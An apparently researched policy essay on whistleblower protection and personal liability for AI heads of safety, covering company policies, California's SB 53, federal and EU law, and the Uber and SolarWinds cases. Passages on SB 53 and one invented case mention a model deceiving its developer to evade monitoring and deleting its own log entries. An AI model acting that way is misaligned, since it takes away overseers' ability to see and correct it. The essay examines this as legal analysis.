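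OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, it dropped the clauses and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements. That summer, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from talking to regulators, which SEC rules forbid. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* quotes one of them describing the contracts' message as "we don't want … employees talking to federal regulators". OpenAI replied that its policy protected legally permitted disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley, who later wrote the main federal bill on the subject, took up the complaint in a letter to Altman (Grassley 2024).

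In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about weren't illegal yet. They asked for anonymous channels to boards and regulators, a culture open to criticism, and no retaliation against people who went public, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*. OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee a week earlier. It answered the letter by saying that it already had this committee and an anonymous hotline, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports.

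### What the companies promise now

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers contractors as well as employees. Staff may go to an outside authority, including Congress, without telling OpenAI first. AIWI, which had reviewed the previous version for OpenAI, called the new one the most comprehensive at any frontier developer (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

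OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Someone who reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, normally gets an acknowledgement within two business days, a fact-finding investigation and an update within 30 days. A safety concern can be about anything from a breach of the Preparedness Framework to a weak launch process. It goes to the compliance team, which consults experts and may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. This review aims to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI stresses that it isn't a formal investigation.

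That is a sensible response to a researcher who fears that nobody senior has seen a test result. It helps a head of safety much less, because he or she has usually given the chief executive the result in person. If the chief executive understood the evidence and chose to launch, the compliance team can properly conclude that the process worked. The experts the team consults may also work for the head of safety.

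OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as reducing someone's responsibilities, but its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exception is necessary, since reporting a concern shouldn't make a bad employee impossible to dismiss. But Twitter and Meta both cited poor performance when they dismissed security leaders who had raised concerns, so the protection depends heavily on who decides whether the feedback was honest.

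Anthropic has a narrower channel for reports that the company may have broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic first published the channel's rules, AIWI noted that they weren't a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handled other lawbreaking under unpublished policies. In March 2026 Anthropic posted a revision that added more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

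The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve launches and is also one of the people who receive these reports. Since a report might be about one of those approvals, staff can instead send it to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people raising safety concerns publicly. These are good rules for a post with conflicting duties, and OpenAI could usefully copy the direct route to a board member. But the channel covers only suspected breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks a launch is dangerous even though Anthropic followed its policy can't use it to report that concern.

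### The researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

No head of safety at a large AI developer is publicly known to have made a formal whistleblower report in 2026. The closest case is that of Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed "adult mode" and raised child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI dismissed her, but she and the company disagree about why.

A case involving less senior people is a better test of OpenAI's promises. Around the start of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three writers who support AI whistleblowers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that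 the company also spoke of a "breach of trust". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety.

Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and had reported it within minutes. Korbak had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked with executives and the board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. All three denied going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders.

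OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so it's hard to judge who is right. A company has to control what its staff tell outsiders, and an evaluator doesn't need every secret. But the researchers' work included talking to evaluators, and two days before the firings OpenAI had signed a White House accord that committed developers to work with evaluators. When it's this unclear what employees may tell evaluators, cautious employees will share less. In their open letter, the three researchers warned of a "chilling" effect on colleagues (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). A head of safety should have the limits on disclosure put in writing for each evaluator before the work starts.

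### California's SB 53, clause by clause

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has extra rules for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. The act lists four kinds of incident:

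- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death, injury or property loss;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Heads of preparedness, alignment and safety systems clearly qualify under the act. An AI developer's CISO probably does too, because protecting the model's weights is part of the job. It is less clear whether a head of trust and safety qualifies if the team deals mostly with fraud and harassment. The act does not cover contractors.

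A covered employee may report a violation of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, according to the statute's text on FindLaw, so someone who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected.

The difficulty is in the definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code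 section 1107*. A fall in share prices doesn't count towards the $1 billion, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2*.

The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The last of these will often be the head of safety. The list doesn't include journalists or independent evaluators, so if OpenAI's fired researchers had told an evaluator about a catastrophic danger, this clause would not have protected them. It's also unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

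SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update each person who makes a report every month and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. A head of safety may be neither an officer nor a director, and the act requires only a "reasonable" process, without expressly stopping them from handling a complaint about themselves. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that employees may stay silent if the channel belongs to an executive they might need to accuse. It also notes that the act doesn't forbid companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

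An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If they were dismissed, for example, they must show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This is the most useful clause for a head of safety, because an employer that cites poor performance must prove it would have dismissed them for that alone. A judge can also order temporary relief on reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, must consider the chilling effect on other staff, and can keep the order in force during an appeal. If the employee wins, the company pays their legal fees.

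The act's financial penalties and remedies are weaker. State penalties for retaliation are capped at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. Luskin (*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, 2025) also criticizes the act for not specifying back pay or punitive damages, although employees can still use remedies from other California laws.

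### Whether the coverage is too narrow

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. In early September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, legislators changed "an employee" to "a covered employee", according to the amendment history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy both regretted the change. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover any safety hazard.

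A covered employee can report a danger before anyone has been hurt. The Public Press overstated the problem when it reported that protection generally begins only after harm has occurred, apart from predicted catastrophes. Three of the four critical safety incidents involve actual harm, but the list of incidents defines which employees are covered, not when their protection begins. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees if they report a legal violation, including a breach of SB 53.

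Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, gave the main defence of the narrower wording. He told the Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that companies had reasonable fears about trade secrets and bad publicity. The institute adds that safety staff are best placed to judge these risks.

The argument about secrets is fairly weak, because the act already limits who can receive a report, and a contractor who tells the Attorney General about a dangerous model hasn't published anything. The narrow wording also harms heads of safety who have full protection themselves. They depend on other people to tell them about problems, including the contractors developers often use to attack a model and look for weaknesses. A contractor who finds a serious but lawful danger takes a risk by pressing the issue, so the head of safety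 may never hear about it.

The 50-casualty threshold is too strict for a field where nobody can accurately predict the number of victims. New York protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without requiring that many casualties. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised annual reports on what covered employees have disclosed (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, Public.Law). Almost no disclosures in the first reports would support the critics, though a safe year would also produce few disclosures.

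### Federal and European protection

Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it as of late August 2026. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the Act's best chance of a vote.

The bill would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It sets no minimum number of casualties for a danger to qualify. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. The version in the defence bill covers contractors as well as employees. Government employees have had protection under a similar standard for decades, and courts haven't required them to wait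 for a catastrophe.

Congress could also weaken the existing rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its final wording, such a law could displace parts of SB 53, and whistleblowers could lose protection unless it included federal protection at least as strong.

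The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. In some cases it also protects disclosure to the public, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time or the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. OpenAI acknowledges these rights in a European appendix to its policy. But a head of safety who works in California for an American company may not be able to rely on them, even if the model is sold in Europe.

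### A dangerous launch that breaks no law

Suppose a developer's new model is very good at breaking into computers. Its misuse filters passed the company's tests, but outside hackers got past them in two days. The head of safety thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that within a year a criminal gang will use the model to shut down a hospital network, killing more than 50 patients. The chief executive reads the evidence, thinks the odds are much lower, and accepts the risk in writing. The company has followed its own framework and described the filters accurately.

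The head of safety is a covered employee under SB 53, and the act sets no minimum probability, so a 1 in 20 chance could well be a material risk. But the report would probably still not qualify, because the gang would be directing the attack, and SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the head of safety feared that the model would attack the hospitals by itself, the same number of deaths would count. Even then, ten separate attacks that killed six people each might not count, because no single incident would kill more than 50 people.

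| Rules | A gang directs the model | The model acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if the company misled investors | Only if the company misled investors |
| SB 53 | Probably no protection | Protection if one incident could harm more than 50 people |
| Proposed federal act | Protection | Protection |
| EU directive | Protection if the head reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Protection if the head reasonably suspects a breach of EU law |

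The launch itself is harder to call lawful under European law than under SB 53. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their safety rules, follow them and report honestly, which this company has done. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a head of safety could reasonably suspect that filters that fail after two days don't meet that requirement.

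Protecting the head of safety also wouldn't stop the launch. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The company's directors are best placed to act in time. Telling them probably counts as a report to someone with authority over the employee, since a board can overrule the chief executive.

The head of safety should write to the board before the launch date, describe how the harm could happen and how many people it could affect, and use only evidence they obtained through their job. Anonymity would give them little protection, because few other people would know enough to write the report. Before writing, they should consult their own lawyer, because the general counsel represents the company.

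## Personal liability after something goes wrong

Suppose the head of safety warns the directors, they let the launch go ahead, and a gang uses the model to shut down a hospital network. Patients' families, shareholders and prosecutors will want to know who was responsible. The company has most of the money, but a court can sometimes also fine or imprison individuals, or order them to pay damages. Whether that could happen to the head of safety depends on the accusation.

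Someone who is liable for an outcome must answer for the harm however careful they were, whereas liability for negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care. Concealment is hiding something from people who are entitled to know it. Liability for a false statement usually requires that the speaker knew it was untrue or didn't care whether it was true. A head of safety could be careless about the hospital risk but honest about it, or could take reasonable care and still be dishonest afterwards.

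American law rarely punishes individuals for outcomes alone. The best-known exception is food and drug law. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over food contaminated by rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that Park's position gave him the power to prevent or correct the problem and that he hadn't done so, not that he intended any harm. Park could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless. That defence would suit a head of safety who can only give advice.

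Executives have occasionally faced personal consequences for negligence after a data breach. In 2023 the FTC issued an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. The FTC blamed Rellas partly for never hiring a senior executive to run security, and its order also applies to certain companies he may run in future. The two best-known cases against security chiefs, at Uber and SolarWinds, were about concealment and false statements.

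### Joe Sullivan and the hackers' contract

Joe Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, when the FTC was already investigating a breach from the year before. A hacker had found a login key in code posted publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used it to download data on tens of thousands of drivers. Sullivan gave the FTC's staff a presentation on Uber's security and testified about its encryption. Soon after testifying in 2016, he learned that hackers had broken in again. They had found the same type of key in Uber's private GitHub account and copied the names and licence numbers of some 600,000 people, according to the appeal ruling reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

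Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan and some colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as research. Sullivan helped draft the agreement. He told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, but not the general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted this kind of data, although the hackers had just taken some that wasn't encrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers hadn't downloaded anything. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

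In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and concealing it from the authorities. Prosecutors wanted a prison sentence, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Neither charge depended on how good Uber's security was. If Sullivan had left the keys in the code himself and then told the FTC about the theft, he would have faced little risk under either law.

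A federal appeals court upheld Joe Sullivan's conviction in March 2025 (Judge McKeown, *USA v. Sullivan*, 2025) and amended its opinion that November without changing the result. McKeown wrote that the verdict underscored the importance of "transparency even in failure situations" (quoted in The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*).

The court decided that a contract signed after a hack can't make the hack lawful. It therefore rejected Sullivan's argument that the non-disclosure agreement had authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The judges also thought a jury could reasonably find that Sullivan knew the hack was a felony, since he had been a prosecutor in a unit that dealt with computer hacking.

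Sullivan argued that the duty to tell the FTC about the breach belonged to Uber, not to him. But a person who deliberately causes a company to break its own duty can also be guilty of obstruction, and the judges saw no realistic way that the jury could have found that Sullivan hid the breach to influence the FTC without also finding that he caused Uber to hide it. They therefore didn't decide whether an executive who merely stays silent can be guilty. Most legal duties to disclose AI risks also belong to companies, so a head of safety who blocked a report that the company had to make would get little help from arguing that the duty was the company's.

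Sullivan's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) then raised a different point with the Supreme Court. It argued that the judge should have explicitly told the jury to look for a "nexus", or sufficient link, between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding, and that appeals courts covering New York and Chicago recognise this requirement. The Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June records only that the justices refused to hear the case. A refusal leaves the conviction in place without endorsing the reasoning behind it. The appeals court's ruling still binds federal trial courts in San Francisco, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

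Many security chiefs thought Sullivan had taken the blame for a shared decision. Kalanick knew about the contract with the hackers and faced no charges, and an Uber lawyer who had worked on it testified under immunity. Two security industry groups supported Sullivan's appeal. They had reason to worry about who else prosecutors might single out. But the complaint about Kalanick is an argument for charging more people, and it doesn't excuse telling the FTC that the data was encrypted. A chief executive's knowledge of a cover-up won't protect a head of safety who carries it out.

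### Timothy Brown and the security page

SolarWinds sells software that companies and governments use to manage their networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in its updates. Thousands of customers had installed the updates. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Timothy Brown, who had led its security work.

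The SEC accused them of misleading investors about the quality of the company's security. Its best evidence was a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described strict rules on passwords and system access. The SEC contrasted it with internal documents, including a 2018 presentation in which Brown warned that the state of security left critical assets "very vulnerable". The SEC objected that customers and investors had read something different from what Brown told his colleagues.

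Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case on 18 July 2024 (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). He rejected the claims that the company's filings with the SEC were false and that its procedures for disclosing incidents had failed. He also rejected the SEC's argument that a law requiring "internal accounting controls" covered cybersecurity, holding that the law was about financial accounting. Only the claims about the Security Statement survived, including fraud claims against Brown.

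The judge assumed that the facts in the complaint were true, as judges do at that stage, and asked whether they would break the law. The ruling therefore didn't establish that the page was false or that Brown had lied. The SEC would have had to prove those facts later, and it never did. The SEC (2025) announced on 20 November 2025 that it and the defendants had agreed to end the case "with prejudice", so it can't bring the same claims again. It said the decision was an exercise of its discretion and didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Another security chief could therefore face a similar claim over a web page, and the part of the 2024 ruling that let this claim proceed would help the SEC to make it.

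Private investors can bring such claims too. Shareholders had sued SolarWinds and Brown in Texas over the same page, and in 2022 a judge let the claim against Brown go ahead. The company later settled the case for $26 million.

### What heads of safety put their names to

AI developers publish far more about the dangers of their products than SolarWinds did about its security, and heads of safety write or approve much of this material. The most detailed document is usually the system card, a report published at a model's launch that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards.

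| Statement | Who reads it | What could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | How the developer tests its models, and what it will do about the results |
| System card or other launch report | The public | What the tests found, and how far outsiders took part |
| Risk report | The public, directors and sometimes outside reviewers | Whether the overall risk is acceptable, and why |
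| Summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Whether a model that staff use could escape their oversight |
| Incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | What happened, and whether it counts as an incident at all |
| Remarks to journalists, investors or officials | Varies | Why a launch went ahead |

If one of these statements were false, the company would usually answer for it first. An individual is a more plausible defendant the more they control the wording and know about the facts. Under federal securities law, for example, the "maker" of a statement is the person with ultimate authority over it, which normally excludes someone who only drafts it. A person who knowingly spreads someone else's false statement can still be liable for fraud. The rule against securities fraud also covers private sales of shares, so a system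 card can matter even if the developer isn't publicly traded.

The authority discussed earlier therefore has a drawback, because it exposes a head of safety to more legal risk. If one of Anthropic's risk reports turned out to be knowingly false, the Responsible Scaling Officer who approved it would be an obvious target for a plaintiff. An OpenAI employee who compiled a launch report for others to approve would be a less obvious target, unless they had invented a test result.

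No head of safety at a large AI developer appears to have been publicly charged, or sued by name, over a model's dangers or a statement about them. The closest lawsuits name other people. In 2024 a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide sued the chatbot company Character.AI and its two founders, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of another teenager sued OpenAI, Altman and up to ten unnamed employees, alleging that those employees had helped to rush GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, through its safety tests. The accusation is mostly one of negligence, and the unnamed employees could in principle include a head of safety. But plaintiffs gain little by suing an employee when the company can pay far more, which may be why no one has tested whether a head of safety can be held personally liable.

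Even an unsuccessful claim could cost a head of safety several years of legal fees. Company insurance for directors and officers often pays these fees, but a head of safety, or even a CISO, may not count as an officer. Before they start, anyone taking either job should get the company's written promise to cover their legal costs.

### SB 53's ban on false statements

California's SB 53 bars frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. A promise in a framework was once only a voluntary commitment, but a company that now claims to have kept it must be telling the truth.

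The act exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. This doesn't cover a statement the developer sincerely believed if nobody ran the obvious test, or a plausible statement that the people who approved it knew was wrong.

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The section doesn't penalise a head of safety, a chief executive or any other individual. The ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty doesn't, so a developer with revenue of $400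 million that lied about its model's catastrophic risk would break the law without facing a penalty under this section.

The maximum penalty is small for a large developer, since even a company just over the $500 million threshold takes in more than $1 million a day. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of September 2025, legislators reduced the figure and added the good-faith exception to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. An auditor might have noticed false claims about a company's framework. Without that requirement, the Attorney General will depend more on insiders, who can report false statements under the act's whistleblower rules.

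### An honest mistake, an omission and a new label

Three invented cases show how much depends on what the head of safety knew.

In the first, a system card states that a model gives novices no meaningful help in growing a dangerous virus. The head of safety approved that sentence after a trial in which 50 novices with the model did no better than 50 without it. Eight months later, police arrest a man with no training who has come close to growing such a virus with the model's help.

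The forecast was wrong, but the developer probably hasn't broken the ban on false statements. The head of safety believed the sentence, and a controlled trial is a reasonable basis for it, especially if the card also described the trial's limits. If a colleague had pointed out before launch that the trial gave each novice only two hours, and nobody had extended it, the head of safety might still have been sincere, but the statement would be harder to call reasonable and the company could face a penalty. If the man had hurt anyone, the victims could also sue for negligence. They would have to show that better testing would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when the harm also depended on a criminal's own decisions.

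In the second case, outside testers get past a model's misuse filter in 3 of 20 attempts, and an employee warns the head of safety in writing that the filter isn't ready. The system card states that the safeguards "held up well under external testing". The head of safety reads both documents and approves the card.

This is close to what the SEC alleged about Brown, that a public page was reassuring while an internal document raised concerns. "Held up well" is vague enough to argue about, since the filter did stop 17 attempts. But the head of safety had a specific warning and approved a sentence that gave readers the opposite impression, so the company would struggle to show good faith. SB 53 wouldn't penalise the head of safety personally, but an investor who bought shares because of the card might sue him or her for fraud. The investor would have to prove that the head of safety knew the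 card was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

The company could avoid most of this by publishing the figure of 3 in 20 and what it did next. It could leave out the testers' method, because SB 53 allows developers to redact information to protect public safety, security or trade secrets. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what they removed and why. Leaving the subject out altogether would be riskier, because a large developer's launch report must summarise the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. A report that omits them can fail to comply even if every sentence in it is true.

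In the third case, a model covered by OpenAI-style monitoring has been deleting entries from its own logs while doing real work inside a company. Staff discover this on 3 March and conclude that it materially increases catastrophic risk. If they are right, it is a critical safety incident under SB 53, and the company has until 18 March to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law doesn't count deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, so the head of safety has the episode recorded as an unplanned evaluation, and nobody files a report.

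Sullivan's contract with the hackers did much the same thing by relabelling a theft as research after it had happened. A new label doesn't change what the staff were doing on the day, and the company would be liable for failing to report. An honest disagreement about whether the deletions increased the risk would be different, because the act leaves that to judgement.

The most dishonest of the three heads of safety might face no personal penalty, even though the company could pay up to $1 million. A model can't commit a felony, so misprision wouldn't apply unless a human criminal was also involved. The obstruction law used against Sullivan requires a pending federal proceeding, and the Office of Emergency Services is a state agency. The relabelling could still be a crime if a federal agency was already investigating the company, or if the head of safety falsified records to influence a federal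 matter, which another law punishes even before a proceeding begins. Older California laws on false documents might also matter if somebody filed one.

### Careful or silent

The case for personal liability is that people take more care when they would bear some of the cost of a mistake. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five American states that limited the damages patients could win for malpractice in the early 2000s. Preventable complications in those states' hospitals became more common relative to states that hadn't changed their rules, which suggests that doctors and hospitals took less care when they had less to lose in court.

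That finding applies only partly to AI. A hospital controls how its staff wash their hands and count instruments, so it can respond to the threat of a lawsuit by doing both better. A head of safety who can only give advice may be able to respond only by resigning or turning down the job. Liability for outcomes or negligence makes more sense for the people who decide on a launch, as it did for Park and Rellas. Liability for lying is easier to justify even for someone with little authority, because anyone can refuse to sign a statement they know is false.

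The main objection is that liability discourages people from writing down what they know. Security chiefs raised it after the SEC sued Brown and used his frank presentation to colleagues as evidence against him. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found a similar effect in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers and investigators. After a breach, lawyers often told the investigators not to write a final report or to leave out recommendations, because a plaintiff might obtain the document, and this left the company with less to learn from. An AI developer that handled failed tests this way would soon have nothing reliable to show its Safety Advisory Group.

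But the lawyers in those interviews were mostly protecting companies, and a head of safety's own interests can differ. A written warning to the directors is the best proof that its author hid nothing, so a head of safety who fears a charge of concealment has a reason to write more when the company's lawyers may want less on paper. A rule that punishes only companies, as SB 53 does, gives the head of safety less personal reason to resist the lawyers.

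In public statements, a developer can avoid making a false claim by making a vague one. One commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* thought the penalty for false statements would do more good than harm if the act also forced developers to say sufficiently detailed things about catastrophic risk. Another commenter pointed out that developers already had reasons to avoid the subject, and someone replied that a law can add to those reasons. The act does require developers to publish something on each topic, but according to the Assembly committee's analysis, it sets no particular standards for these disclosures. "We conducted extensive testing" is therefore safer for a developer than "testers got past the filter in 3 of 20 attempts", though the second is far more useful. No study yet shows whether system cards have become vaguer since the act took effect in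 January 2026. Someone could check by counting the specific results in cards from before and after.

Air traffic control offers the best evidence that the law can encourage people to report mistakes and still punish those who hide them. Until 2001, Danish controllers risked punishment for reporting their own mistakes, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Denmark then made reports confidential, protected controllers who reported promptly, and made failure to report an offence. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year. They are very unlikely to have made sixty times as many mistakes, so most must previously have gone unreported.

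SB 53 has part of this arrangement. It protects honest and reasonable statements, and it exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the digest published by CalMatters. It doesn't stop a plaintiff from using a prompt and honest report against the person who wrote it, and it has no penalty for an individual who deliberately hides an incident. California could add that protection and that penalty. The changes would reduce the legal risk for the head of safety who trusted the trial of 50 novices and increase it for the one who fabricated an evaluation.

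## Certification duties and named accountable executives

California's SB 53 doesn't require anyone to assure the state, in a signed statement, that a company has reported what it should, so the head of safety who recorded a real incident as an evaluation never had to do so. Laws on banking, company accounts and online platforms do attach an executive's name to a company's compliance, though in different ways.

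A certification is a signed statement to an authority that an organisation meets stated requirements, and the signer is mainly responsible for the statement being true. Under a designation rule, the company names someone as responsible for an area, but that person may face no penalty. For example, the UK government's voluntary *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* recommends that boards agree on senior ownership of cyber risks. A personal duty to take reasonable steps is stricter, because a regulator can punish the named person for doing too little to keep the company within the rules.

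Suppose a developer releases a model without running a test that the law requires. Someone who certified that the company had run every required test has signed a false statement. Someone whom the company merely designated will be contacted by the regulator. Someone with a duty to take reasonable steps will have to show what they did to make sure the test happened, such as asking to see the results.

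### Two signatures in New York

Since 2018, the New York Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rule. In the introduction to an early text of the rule, the department wrote that senior management must "take this issue seriously" and file the certification.

The first version had two weaknesses. It didn't require the chief executive or the CISO to sign, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It also didn't let a company certify unless it met every requirement that applied to it, as JD Supra explained before the first deadline. Even a minor gap that the company had quickly closed ruled out certification, according to BakerHostetler, another law firm. A company with a single missing control could therefore only file a false certificate or none at all, and either could get it into trouble.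 In 2022 the vision insurer EyeMed paid $4.5 million after a breach, partly because the department found that it had wrongly certified compliance for several years.

The department amended the rule in 2023. The company's highest-ranking executive and its CISO must now both sign either a certification that the company "materially" complied during the previous year or an acknowledgment of noncompliance. If there is no CISO, the senior officer responsible for the cybersecurity programme signs in the CISO's place, under the clause reproduced in myctrl.tools' *500.17(b)(2)*. The acknowledgment lists each section the company failed to meet, describes how badly it failed, and either gives a date for fixing the problem or confirms that it is already fixed.

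The company must keep the supporting documents for five years, according to *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, which Big I New York, an association of insurance agents, wrote for its members. Many of those members are small agencies where the owner also looks after security and so signs twice, which means the second signature doesn't provide a check on the first.

In a larger company, the second signature gives the CISO some leverage. A CISO who has asked all year for money to replace an old login system can tell the chief executive in March that they will sign only an acknowledgment. The chief executive then has to pay for the new system or admit the gap to the regulator, and can't later claim that nobody mentioned it. However, the department's published penalties for false certifications have been against companies, and it doesn't appear to have fined a CISO for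 signing one.

### Named managers in Britain

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives a named manager a much narrower job. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from a platform, it can also require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure it answers properly. If the company fails to answer or knowingly gives false information, a manager who didn't take all reasonable steps to prevent this also commits an offence. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison. Under these provisions, the manager is criminally liable only for the company's answers to Ofcom, not for the platform's safety.

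UK banks have worked under a broader system, the Senior Managers Regime, since 2016. A parliamentary commission had concluded that bankers escaped responsibility for the failures behind the 2008 financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Regulators now approve each senior manager in advance. The bank writes a statement of each manager's responsibilities and a map to show that there are no gaps between them. The FCA, one of the two regulators, lists in its rulebook responsibilities that banks must assign to someone, including training staff in the conduct rules.

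If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for the part of the business where the breach occurred. The regulator has to show that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the requirement before it came into force.

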